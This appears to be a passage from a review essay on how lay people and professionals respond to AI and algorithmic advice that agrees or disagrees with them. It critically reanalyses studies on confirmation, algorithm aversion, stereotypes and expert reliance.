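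Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 people, who judged which of two boxes contained more dots after seeing them for 160 milliseconds. Each participant then heard the recorded opinion of one of four fictional advisers, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others got no feedback on individual answers, but the more accurate advisers still influenced them more. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups, although they could have missed a modest one with only 23 people in each.

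### Shared blind spots

A model's errors are often related to its user's, as with the hospital model trained on its doctors' decisions. Suppose that many of the loan officer's mistakes come from underrating self-employed applicants. The table compares two models on 100 applicants, using the profiles of two advisers from Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment:

| | Model that catches her errors | Model that shares her errors |
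|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her when she is right (70 applicants) | 55 | 55 |
| Agrees with her when she is wrong (30 applicants) | 5 | 25 |
| Total agreement | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

If she judges by agreement, she will choose the worse model. The 80% agreement should make her suspicious, because if their errors were independent, she and the model would agree at most 70% of the time, even if the model were perfect. Either she is more accurate than she thinks, which is the more flattering explanation, or the model makes the same mistakes as she does. She cannot tell which without seeing outcomes.

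The worse model can also mislead her about individual applicants. She is right in 55 of the 80 cases where it agrees with her (69%) and in 15 of the 20 where it disagrees (75%). Its agreement should therefore make her slightly less sure of herself, but this false confirmation will probably reassure her. When the better model agrees with her, she is right 92% of the time, compared with 38% when it disagrees.

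It will help her to look only at the cases where she feels sure if she tends to feel unsure when she is wrong. Suppose she is sure about 50 of the applicants and right about all of them. Both models would then agree with her on about 39, so she would no longer prefer the worse one. But if she is wrong about 20 of those 50, the better model would agree with her on about 27 and the worse one on about 40.

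Pescetelli and Yeung gave 46 new participants advisers with these two profiles, plus one that was high in both accuracy and agreement and one that was low in both. Without feedback, people reported more trust in advisers that agreed with them more often, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. Accuracy did have a small effect on how far people moved towards the advice. Even with feedback, when two advisers were equally accurate, people had more trust in the one that agreed with them more often.

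A further experiment, with 50 people, used three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. The first agreed with participants' correct answers more often when they felt sure, the second agreed more often when they felt unsure, and the third's agreement did not depend on their confidence. Participants without feedback trusted the first adviser more than the third, but the evidence that they also trusted it more than the second was inconclusive. Participants with feedback trusted the first adviser least.

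People might judge a source in some other way, perhaps by the quality of its arguments. Jones and colleagues compared the chatbot that was wrong in its first four conversations with one that was right in all four. The students had felt sure of their answers to those four questions, but two were wrong. The accurate chatbot agreed with their two correct answers and the inaccurate one agreed with their two mistakes. Agreement was therefore 50% for both, so the students could not tell the chatbots apart by how often each agreed with them.

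Without feedback, the students couldn't tell the accurate chatbot from the inaccurate one either. On a fifth question, which they were unsure about, 90% switched to the chatbot's answer if it had always been right before, and 89% did if it had always been wrong. In a later experiment, students had answered the fifth question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 38% of them if it had been right before and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that may be due to chance. Among students who had seen the correct answers to the earlier questions, it persuaded 67% and 21%, respectively.

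When the chatbot disagreed with the students in their first conversation, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 57% of the time if it was arguing for a falsehood. The students resisted some false claims, but without feedback this did not make them rely less on the chatbot later.

### Agreement between parts of the same system

People can also mistake agreement among a system's own outputs for evidence that it is accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI system gave each of them an overall verdict. Half also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications.

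The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate accuracy. When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow more of the correct overall verdicts (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and override fewer of the wrong ones (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the partial verdicts conflicted, showing them had almost no effect.

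Both verdicts came from the same language model, GPT-5.1, and could contain the same mistakes, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The participants' reaction was still understandable, because nobody had told them that agreement was uninformative, and in many real systems conflict between the parts signals a likely error. The extra reliance even improved their decisions slightly, because the system was more accurate than they were.

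The evidence on wrong verdicts is limited because only eight of the cars had both a wrong overall verdict and parts that agreed with each other. Participants also gave no initial judgment, so nobody can calculate a switch rate.

### What an accuracy figure changes

People seem to stop relying on agreement once they have better evidence of a model's accuracy. In Lu and Yin's remaining experiment, 466 people judged the same 20 confident cases as in the first, with a model that agreed with the majority in either 50% or 80% of them. The researchers then told them the model's overall accuracy, also either 50% or 80%, but not which predictions had been right.

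On the ten unsure cases that followed, people relied more on the model with 80% accuracy. Earlier agreement had no significant effect overall. Among people who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more often still thought it more competent and reliable, but if anything they followed it less, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagree with an accurate model start to doubt themselves. They have good reason to, because frequent disagreement with such a model limits how often they can be right. Someone who disagreed with half the predictions of a model that was 80% accurate could have been right at most 70% of the time, while someone who disagreed with only 20% of them could have been right every time.

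An accuracy figure based on a short track record, such as 20 cases, can mislead. A model with a long-run accuracy of 65% would score 80% or more in about 12% of 20-case samples.

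## Do people still follow advice that contradicts them, and does it matter that it comes from a machine?

People usually move towards advice that contradicts them, but only part of the way. Psychologists first studied this with human advisers.

### Near and distant advice

In 2004 the psychologist Ilan Yaniv had people estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them advice that was close to their own estimate, moderately far from it, or very far from it. They gave the most weight to the closest advice and the least to the furthest. Two later studies that involved Yaniv or built on his work seemed to agree. In one, people with several advisers appeared to ignore the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest.

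People can be right to discount advice that is far from their own estimate. If the hospital manager who expects 100 admissions knows that the model is as accurate as their own judgment and that its errors are independent of theirs, averaging the two forecasts is best whatever the model predicts. But if the model might be broken, a forecast of 400 is a sign that it is, and the manager should give it less weight than a forecast of 120.

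In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that people gave less weight to advice when it was very far from their own estimate and also when it was very near. Yaniv had sorted advice into three groups by distance, which would hide any variation within the nearest group, so their six experiments treated distance as continuous. When advice was near, people were much more likely to keep their first estimate unchanged. A manager who expects 100 admissions and sees a forecast of 105 may take it as confirmation.

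A low weight does not mean a small movement, because the weight of advice is a fraction of the gap. These invented figures for the manager follow the pattern that Schultze and colleagues found:

| Model's forecast | Gap | Weight of advice | Manager moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 5 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 120 | 20 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 160 | 60 | 0.30 | 18 |
| 220 | 120 | 0.20 | 24 |

The forecast of 220 gets less than half the weight of the forecast of 120, but it changes the manager's final estimate far more. Whether strong disagreement appears to make a model more or less influential therefore depends on whether influence is measured by how far the estimate moves or by the weight the forecast gets.

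The distinction also separates two theories. Social judgment theory, which psychologists developed around 1960 to explain changes of attitude, predicts that moderately distant messages move people most and very distant ones move them less. Suppose the weight falls in a straight line as the distance d grows, so that it equals a − bd. Then

movement = weight × distance = ad − bd²

which rises until d reaches a/2b and then falls. The alternative is that a disagreement works like a push, and a bigger push produces a bigger response, although each extra unit may add less than the one before. Schultze and colleagues found that movement kept increasing with distance, which fits the second theory better. It presumably stops somewhere, since a forecast of 10,000 admissions would only convince the manager that the model was broken.

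The closer the advice was to people's own estimates, the more confident they became, even if they did not change the estimate at all. The weight of advice doesn't measure this effect. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* also reports that when good advisers largely agree with a person, the person's estimate hardly moves but their confidence rises significantly. Most people are too confident to begin with, so agreement can leave them worse calibrated while their accuracy stays the same.

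### Changing a diagnosis

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when an AI symptom checker agrees or disagrees with them. The 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a spoken recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so that the "AI" confirmed each participant's choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four.

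Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases where the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% of cases where it agreed. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction.

If confirmation bias affects revisions, it should make people revise less often after the AI contradicts them than the evidence warrants. Comparing how often they revise after contradiction and after agreement cannot show that. A participant who copied every recommendation would show an even larger gap than the one observed, revising 100% of the time after contradiction and never after agreement, despite having no preference for supporting evidence. People may also keep a diagnosis the AI supported because changing it would mean rejecting both their own opinion and the AI's in favour of a third that nobody has recommended.

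Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference to the AI could by itself explain the revisions. They base their case for confirmation bias mainly on confidence, arguing that someone who simply deferred would adjust about equally in both directions. But confidence after a switch refers to a new diagnosis, which weakens this argument.

Consider two participants who are each 60% sure of their diagnosis and think the other two are equally likely. One believes the AI is right 80% of the time and the other believes it is right 40% of the time. If both follow the rules of probability exactly, and think the AI is equally likely to make either possible mistake, they end up here:

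| | Thinks the AI is 80% accurate | Thinks the AI is 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI agrees | Keeps the diagnosis, 92% sure | Keeps the diagnosis, 67% sure |
| AI contradicts | Switches, 67% sure of the new diagnosis | Keeps the diagnosis, 56% sure |

On average, their confidence rises by about 20 percentage points when the AI agrees with them and by about 1 point when it contradicts them. One of the two switches when contradicted, and neither switches when the AI agrees. These results are close to what the experiment found, even though neither person is biased. The real participants split the same way. Those who switched became slightly more confident (+0.24), and those who kept their diagnosis became slightly less confident (−0.36).

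The researchers repeated the analysis using only the cases where people kept their first diagnosis, and the difference in confidence remained. It would also remain in the example, with a rise of 20 points and a fall of 4, because leaving out the switches removes the people who trusted the AI most from the contradiction cases but not from the agreement cases. Participants may still have been biased, but to find out, the researchers would have needed to ask each person how accurate they thought the AI was.

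The switching rate is high enough to matter in either case. When the AI contradicted them, 79% of participants changed at least one diagnosis, even though nobody had told them it performed well. They were mostly under 35, though, and because the patients were fictional, they had less reason to defend their first choice than someone worried about their own symptoms would.

### Moving towards advice that seems wrong

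Participants in that experiment chose between three diagnoses, which gives no measure of how far they disagreed with the AI, so it cannot show whether people respond differently to large and small disagreements. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American investors rank three real but unnamed pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The researchers had chosen the companies so that any order was defensible. After discussing their ranking with a chatbot, which argued for an order the researchers had assigned to it in advance, participants ranked the companies again.

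The researchers measured disagreement as a distance, the total number of places the companies would have to move to turn one ranking into the other. If the chatbot argues for A, B, C and the participant prefers B, A, C, two companies are each one place off, so the distance is 2. If the participant prefers C, B, A, the distance is 4, the maximum. About 15% of participants started in full agreement with the chatbot, 38% started at a distance of 2, and 47% started at 4.

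People who started further from the chatbot's ranking moved more towards it (a correlation of 0.40). They also rated that ranking as less correct afterwards (−0.23), which corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale between those who agreed from the start and those who disagreed most.

Much of the first result arises because people who started further away had more room to move closer. Someone at a distance of 4 can move four places, someone at 2 can move only two, and someone who already agrees can't move closer at all. When the researchers divided each person's movement by their starting distance, the relationship disappeared. On average, people who started at 2 closed 50% of the gap (about 1 place) and people who started at 4 closed 45% (about 1.8 places). The difference in percentages could easily be due to chance. Greater disagreement therefore made people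 neither more willing to yield nor noticeably more resistant.

Random changes of mind would also produce some of the correlation, because anyone who starts at the maximum distance cannot move further away. But only one of the 240 participants ended up further from the chatbot's ranking than they started, so the changes were not random.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that people shifted towards a recommendation even while judging it less correct. This is true of the group but may not be true of many individuals. Among the people whose initial rankings were furthest from the chatbot's, some adopted its ranking and others did not move at all, and those who did not move could account for most of the low ratings. A person can reasonably move towards a recommendation while judging it less correct, since a claim that makes its source less credible can still be evidence that the claim is true. The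 published correlations don't show how often this happened.

Another result from the experiment is better evidence that advice can become more influential without seeming more credible. For a random half of the participants, the chatbot linked its arguments to their own lives, including their job, income and values. In this group 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. Yet the two groups gave the chatbot similar ratings for correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness, even though those who got the personal arguments reported feeling more influenced.

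Disagreement also seems to have lowered participants' opinion of the advice more than their opinion of the chatbot. There was no clear relationship between how far their initial rankings were from the chatbot's and how much they trusted it or how intelligent they thought it was. But this chatbot had at least five messages in which to argue for its ranking, and a risk score on a hospital ward has no such opportunity. Participants also knew there were good arguments for other rankings, so disagreement was weak evidence that the chatbot was incompetent.

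### Confident accusations

People may be less willing to follow an AI if doing so means accusing someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read ten statements about events such as a car accident or an operation, half of which contained lies. An AI had rated each statement on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants gave their own rating on the same scale. The researchers told one group that the AI was 54% accurate and the other that it was 89% accurate, and made its verdicts match these figures.

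After conversion to a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth), participants' ratings were on average 19 points higher than the AI's when it had called a statement a lie, and 5 points lower when it had called a statement true. The gap was larger when the AI was more confident that a statement was a lie, but it did not depend on the AI's confidence when it called a statement true.

The researchers interpret this as an aversion to confident accusations, but some of the pattern could be simple arithmetic. Imagine a participant who ignores the AI and rates every statement 75 because most people tell the truth. Her rating is 20 points from the AI's when it gives a 55 or a 95, 30 points away when it makes a hesitant accusation of 45, and 70 points away when it makes a confident one of 5. Her ratings follow the same pattern even though she has shown no special dislike of confident accusations.

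The real participants clearly did not ignore the AI, because those with the accurate one were much better at telling lies from truths. But they saw its verdict before giving their own, so nobody can calculate how far it changed their judgment. A participant who would have said 75 but settled on 40 after seeing an AI rating of 5 has moved halfway towards the AI, yet this study would record only that their answer was 35 points away from the AI's.

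The accuracy participants lost by not always following the accurate AI is easier to establish. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen lie, so chance is 0.5. The AI alone scored 0.90, and participants who used it scored 0.76. Since people alone are close to chance at spotting lies, the AI probably helped them a great deal, but they would have done even better by copying it. With the inaccurate AI, participants scored 0.57 and the AI alone scored 0.54, but the difference is not reliable.

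Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies deviated more from its judgments (a correlation of 0.34). Even those told that the AI was 89% accurate rated their own performance slightly above the AI's on average. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar without a good reason, which a number on a slider does not provide.

In an earlier lie-detection experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who asked to see an algorithm's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown the predictions automatically. Asking for advice may make people more committed to using it, or the people who ask may be those who already trust it.

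### Machines compared with people

All of these participants might have treated a human adviser in the same way, so other researchers have compared the two directly.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people choose between human forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well past applicants had done. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus for ten applicants, which paid a dollar for each forecast that came close enough. Before choosing, some saw the model's results on 15 other applicants, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither.

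In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was more accurate than the people. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, many drivers would forgive themselves for choosing a slow route to work but would stop trusting a navigation system that had sent them the same way.

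In this work, people who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human forecasts. Participants started out willing to use the model and lost confidence in it when they saw that it was imperfect. The results therefore do not show that people distrust algorithms in general, although many researchers have since cited them as evidence of this.

Participants in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues turned away from the model because they saw it make errors, not because it contradicted them. In practice, though, people who feel sure of their own answer may treat a contradiction as an error, and could lose confidence in a model that disagrees with them as quickly as in one they had watched fail. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, because the participants who saw the model's forecasts before choosing also saw the true outcomes.

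By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some participants read that the figure was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Their confidence also rose more after the algorithm's advice.

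People showed the same preference when they forecast the popularity of songs and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. When the researchers described the attraction experiment to 199 people who study such questions, those people predicted the opposite result.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still prefer their own judgment to both. The advice of 163 pounds came from the guesses of 415 people and was one pound off, so participants would have done best to adopt it almost entirely. They could not have known how accurate it was, and even those who thought it came from an algorithm moved less than halfway toward it. If the researchers had tested only advice attributed to an algorithm, they might have mistaken this reluctance for algorithm aversion.

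The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between an algorithm's and another person's. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Making an AI seem more human does not necessarily make people more likely to follow its advice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues gave their symptom checker a lifelike voice, with breaths and hesitations, for half of each participant's cases and a flat synthetic voice for the other half. Participants rated the lifelike voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but the researchers found no difference in how the two voices affected their diagnoses. Both voices sounded fairly artificial, so a recording of a real person might have had more effect.

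### Attachment to one's own forecast

People who have worked on a forecast may be reluctant to give it up for another, whether the other comes from a person or an algorithm. In an experiment where they choose between their own forecast and an algorithm's, this reluctance would look like algorithm aversion.

Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, tried to avoid the problem by not letting people make a forecast first. In their first experiment, 138 people with business experience imagined being a division's head of finance and received two forecasts of sales growth. The 4.2% forecast always came from a management accountant, while the 5.9% forecast came from either a second accountant or an algorithm. The source of the 5.9% forecast had been either as accurate as the first accountant or much more accurate, with less than half the total error. Participants could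 combine the two forecasts however they liked.

The final forecasts can be converted into a weight for the second source, where 0 means that participants reported 4.2% and 1 means that they reported 5.9%:

| Second source | As accurate as the first | More accurate than the first |
|---|---|---|
| Another accountant | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Algorithm | 0.27 | 0.30 |

None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that they found no aversion to algorithms as such. But with about 35 people in each group, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate aversion. For the more accurate algorithm, the 95% interval is about 0.08 to 0.51.

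The table also shows that participants made poor use of a good track record. They should have given an equally accurate source a weight of about 0.5 and a much more accurate one considerably more. Kotzian and colleagues report that participants noticed when the second accountant had a better record but not when the algorithm did. The evidence for that is weak in this experiment, because even the effect for the accountant was only marginally significant. The researchers report the same pattern in a second experiment with 204 people and a larger gap in accuracy.

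The researchers attribute much of the aversion in earlier studies to people's sense of owning their forecasts. They infer this from what happened when ownership was absent. No group in their study made its own forecast first, so they cannot show that ownership would have brought the aversion back. Their participants also never saw the algorithm make a mistake in a task they were doing themselves, and seeing such mistakes is what put people off in the earlier work.

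Logg and colleagues' results support the ownership explanation, since people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. But one study by Dietvorst and colleagues counts against it as a complete explanation, because people who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it when the alternative was an anonymous stranger's forecasts. The most plausible reading is that people overvalue their own judgment against any adviser and, separately, forgive a machine's visible mistakes less easily than a person's.

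An experiment could test whether people resist advice because they have already made their own forecast, because it comes from a machine, or because they have seen it err. It could have a random half of participants make a forecast before they see any advice, label the same advice as human or algorithmic, and show some participants its past errors. If people resist mainly because they are attached to their own forecasts, hiding the fact that advice comes from a machine will not help much. Some companies already do something close to hiding it. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes for customers partly by algorithm, puts a personal note from a stylist in each box. A nurse who has just examined a patient has her own judgment to defend whether a warning comes from a person or a machine, so letting users adjust a tool's forecast may help more than disguising its source.

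## How do trained professionals react when a model contradicts them?

Professionals base their initial judgments on years of training, so they might resist a contradicting model more than lay people do. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security forecasters did resist more, which made them less accurate. Researchers have since tested police officers, psychologists, civil servants and doctors. Many of them trusted a model less when its output did not fit what they expected, but some groups still revised their judgments substantially towards it.

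### Police officers and escape routes

The Dutch police are developing software that predicts how offenders will flee from a crime. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock version on 124 officers. Each officer read up to three short cases (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing), which produced 294 responses. A map showed two places where the officer could help seal off the area, and the AI recommended one of them.

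The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place fitted their professional judgment. Officers said that cash-machine robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the place near the motorway counted as a match and the other as a mismatch. Each participant received one of the two recommendations at random.

On a scale from 1 to 7, officers rated their trust in matching recommendations at about 5.25 and in mismatching ones at about 4.87. The gap is statistically clear but small. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought, which is too strong, because trust in the mismatching ones was still well above the midpoint of the scale. (Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference.)

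The mismatches may also have been milder than the researchers intended. Officers rated how well each recommendation fitted their professional judgment. Judging from the published averages, they gave the supposed mismatches about 4.2 out of 7. Many officers evidently did not feel contradicted at all, so a real contradiction might have reduced their trust in the AI more.

The effect of a match on what officers did is less clear. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended place (95% interval 1% to 62%). If a match affected choices only by raising trust, an officer who would otherwise have followed the AI half the time would follow it about 52% of the time. The total effect of a match is probably much larger, but mostly because officers would have gone to the matching place anyway. The researchers gave some officers no recommendation, which could have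 shown where officers go unaided, but they left that group out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

### Expertise as a reason to resist

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar pattern in mental health care. They showed professionals and psychology students descriptions of patients, along with a mock AI system's assessment and its advice on how urgently each patient needed care and what kind. Participants trusted the AI more, and said they were more likely to accept its recommendation, when it agreed with their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when it disagreed. Because participants reported how likely they were to accept the advice, the result concerns their intentions more than their decisions.

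Experts can have good reason to be more sceptical. Suppose a diagnosis has two possible answers, an AI is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the clinician's. When a clinician who is right 90% of the time disagrees with the AI, she is correct in 69% of those cases and should usually keep her answer. A clinician who is right 70% of the time is correct in only 37% of them and should usually switch.

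This justifies scepticism in people who are more accurate, but Bashkirova and Krpan measured only self-reported expertise. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that more experienced clinicians, who typically perform better, trusted AI less than their junior colleagues did. That makes sense for the group as a whole, but individual clinicians often could not tell which recommendations were correct, so the ones they doubted were not necessarily the wrong ones.

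### Advice that fits a stereotype

A recommendation that confirms someone's initial judgment may be confirming a prejudice. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) use the term "selective adherence" to mean following advice more readily because it matches a stereotype of the person it concerns.

In three experiments, participants acted as board members of a Dutch school who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which evidence to believe.

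The first experiment tested 605 members of the public, a relevant group because volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. Only about 12% let the lowest-scoring teacher go, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. Most people went by the written evaluation. The result does not suggest automation bias, which would have led people to follow the algorithm more often than the consultants. It does not show a particular resistance to machines either, because people ignored the consultants just as often.

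In the second experiment, also with members of the public, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated it with civil servants. The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent let that teacher go:

| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
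| Public, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Overall, members of the public let the teacher go in 12.3% of cases if she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as evidence that people selectively follow advice from both consultants and algorithms. However, the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and nearly all of it comes from people who thought consultants had produced the scores. Among those who thought an algorithm had, the difference was one percentage point. The experiment was too small to show that the two sources differ, but it provides only weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

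The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who were less likely to let the teacher go if she had a Moroccan surname and less likely to follow a score if it came from an algorithm.

The researchers surveyed the civil servants in February 2021, just after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm to flag benefit claims for officials to check, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them of foreign descent, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair that January. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of algorithm use by public bodies.

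Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. The wariness fits this explanation well, since the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no clear difference in how often they followed the algorithm (6.9%) and the consultants (8.8%). The scandal is a less certain explanation for the effect of the surname, which also appeared with the consultants' scores. Civil servants may have wanted to appear fair, especially as the invitation came from a panel with links to the government, and the scandal would have strengthened that wish too. Professional training might also have helped, although the researchers doubt it because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. Separating these explanations would have required a similar survey of civil servants from before the scandal.

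Court records provide some further evidence, from real decisions rather than survey answers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's (2018) analysis of records from Kentucky, where judges have had to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges were more likely to accept a low score for white defendants and to override a similar score for Black defendants, although other differences between the cases could explain this pattern.

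### When the model repeats an expert's mistake

Professionals who give more credence to a model that agrees with them risk false confirmation. Pathologists face this risk when they estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample, the test may come back falsely negative, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

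In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate this share in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated it again for the same images with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second timer for half of the images.

To look for false confirmation, the researchers selected cases in which an expert's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points. In 78 of these, the AI's prediction was close to the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, it was more than 15 points away from the first estimate. The researchers then worked out how much each figure seemed to influence the final one:

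| | AI close, with a similar error | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of AI's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Expert's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts gave more weight to the AI when it repeated their mistakes. But the way they selected cases could have produced some of this difference. Suppose the true share is 40%, an expert first says 60%, and the AI predicts 40%. If the expert adopts the AI's figure, her final estimate is correct and the case is dropped from the analysis, whereas it is kept if she stays at 60%. The right-hand column therefore leaves out cases in which experts followed a distant but accurate prediction, which makes them look more stubborn than they were. The left-hand column doesn't have this problem, because the AI was always wrong in those cases.

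The difference in confidence is easier to believe, since lay people's confidence also rises when advice is close to their own estimate. Some of the difference may still come from the images, because people and software probably agree more often on easy images.

When a model confirms an expert's wrong answer, it can do harm even if the expert weighs advice the same way as before, because agreement gives the expert no reason to look again. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study of doctors who judged the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of them revised a wrong answer after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of the study's errors.

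*AI and XAI second opinion* summarises a dispute among medical ethicists over whether an AI can provide a doctor's second opinion. Kempt and Nagel argue that it can, unless its opinion differs significantly from the doctor's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, nobody else would look at a case in which the doctor and the AI had made the same mistake. How much this matters depends on how often such mistakes happen, and they are very hard to detect.

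### Abandoning a correct answer

Professionals can also give up a correct judgment because a model contradicts it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for this in what appears to be the same pathology experiment. They counted cases in which an expert's first estimate was correct but the estimate made with the AI was wrong because of the AI's error. The rate was about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in an earlier review of other medical fields. The AI still improved the experts' accuracy overall.

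The two estimates were made two weeks apart, so experts probably got some images wrong the second time for reasons unrelated to the AI. A comparison group that made both estimates without the AI would have shown how many.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts under time pressure also relied more on the AI in general, and those with more professional experience relied on it less.

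### What professionals say they would do

In a survey in Jordan, Yousef, Shdeifat and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, asked 172 ophthalmologists and 353 medical students whom they would believe in two hypothetical disagreements between a clinician and an AI about refractive surgery, which corrects eyesight. When the clinician expected a good result but the AI advised against operating, 72% of the ophthalmologists and 79% of the students sided with the AI. When the AI recommended surgery and the clinician advised against it, 91% of all respondents sided with the clinician.

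Yousef and colleagues suggest that doctors trust AI mainly to prevent harm. The doctors' answers could also reflect caution about surgery rather than any opinion of AI. Refractive surgery is rarely urgent, so a doctor might refuse to operate whenever anyone raises a serious objection. That doctor would side with whichever advised against surgery, the AI in the first case and the clinician in the second, even if she thought both were equally reliable. The researchers could have tested this by adding a case in which two clinicians disagreed.

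Responses also depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked more generally about conflicts between human judgment and AI, 94% of the same ophthalmologists chose human judgment. Most of them must therefore have preferred human judgment in general but sided with the AI in the case where it advised against surgery.

*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), an older survey, found a similar general preference. In October 2019, the researchers asked medical students at two Munich universities what should happen if a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagreed about a treatment. Of the 833 who answered, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. The students had just started their training and had little experience of either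 kind of judgment.

Surveys like these record what people think doctors should do, which may differ from what doctors would do when treating a real patient. They also usually don't specify how sure the doctor is or how far apart the two opinions are. Respondents who settle a dispute between an imaginary clinician and an AI have no judgment of their own to defend. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students rated a chatbot low as a source of advice just after most of them had switched to its answer. Doctors' statements may be no better a guide to their behaviour.

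### Professionals who move towards the model

Professionals often seem much less resistant when researchers measure how far they change a numerical estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pálfi and colleagues in which general practitioners assessed patients' cancer risk with an AI's help. The practitioners' average weight of advice was about 0.54, compared with about 0.30 in typical studies of advice. The pathologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.43 even when it was more than 15 points from their own, and the true figure is probably higher because of the cases that dropped out.

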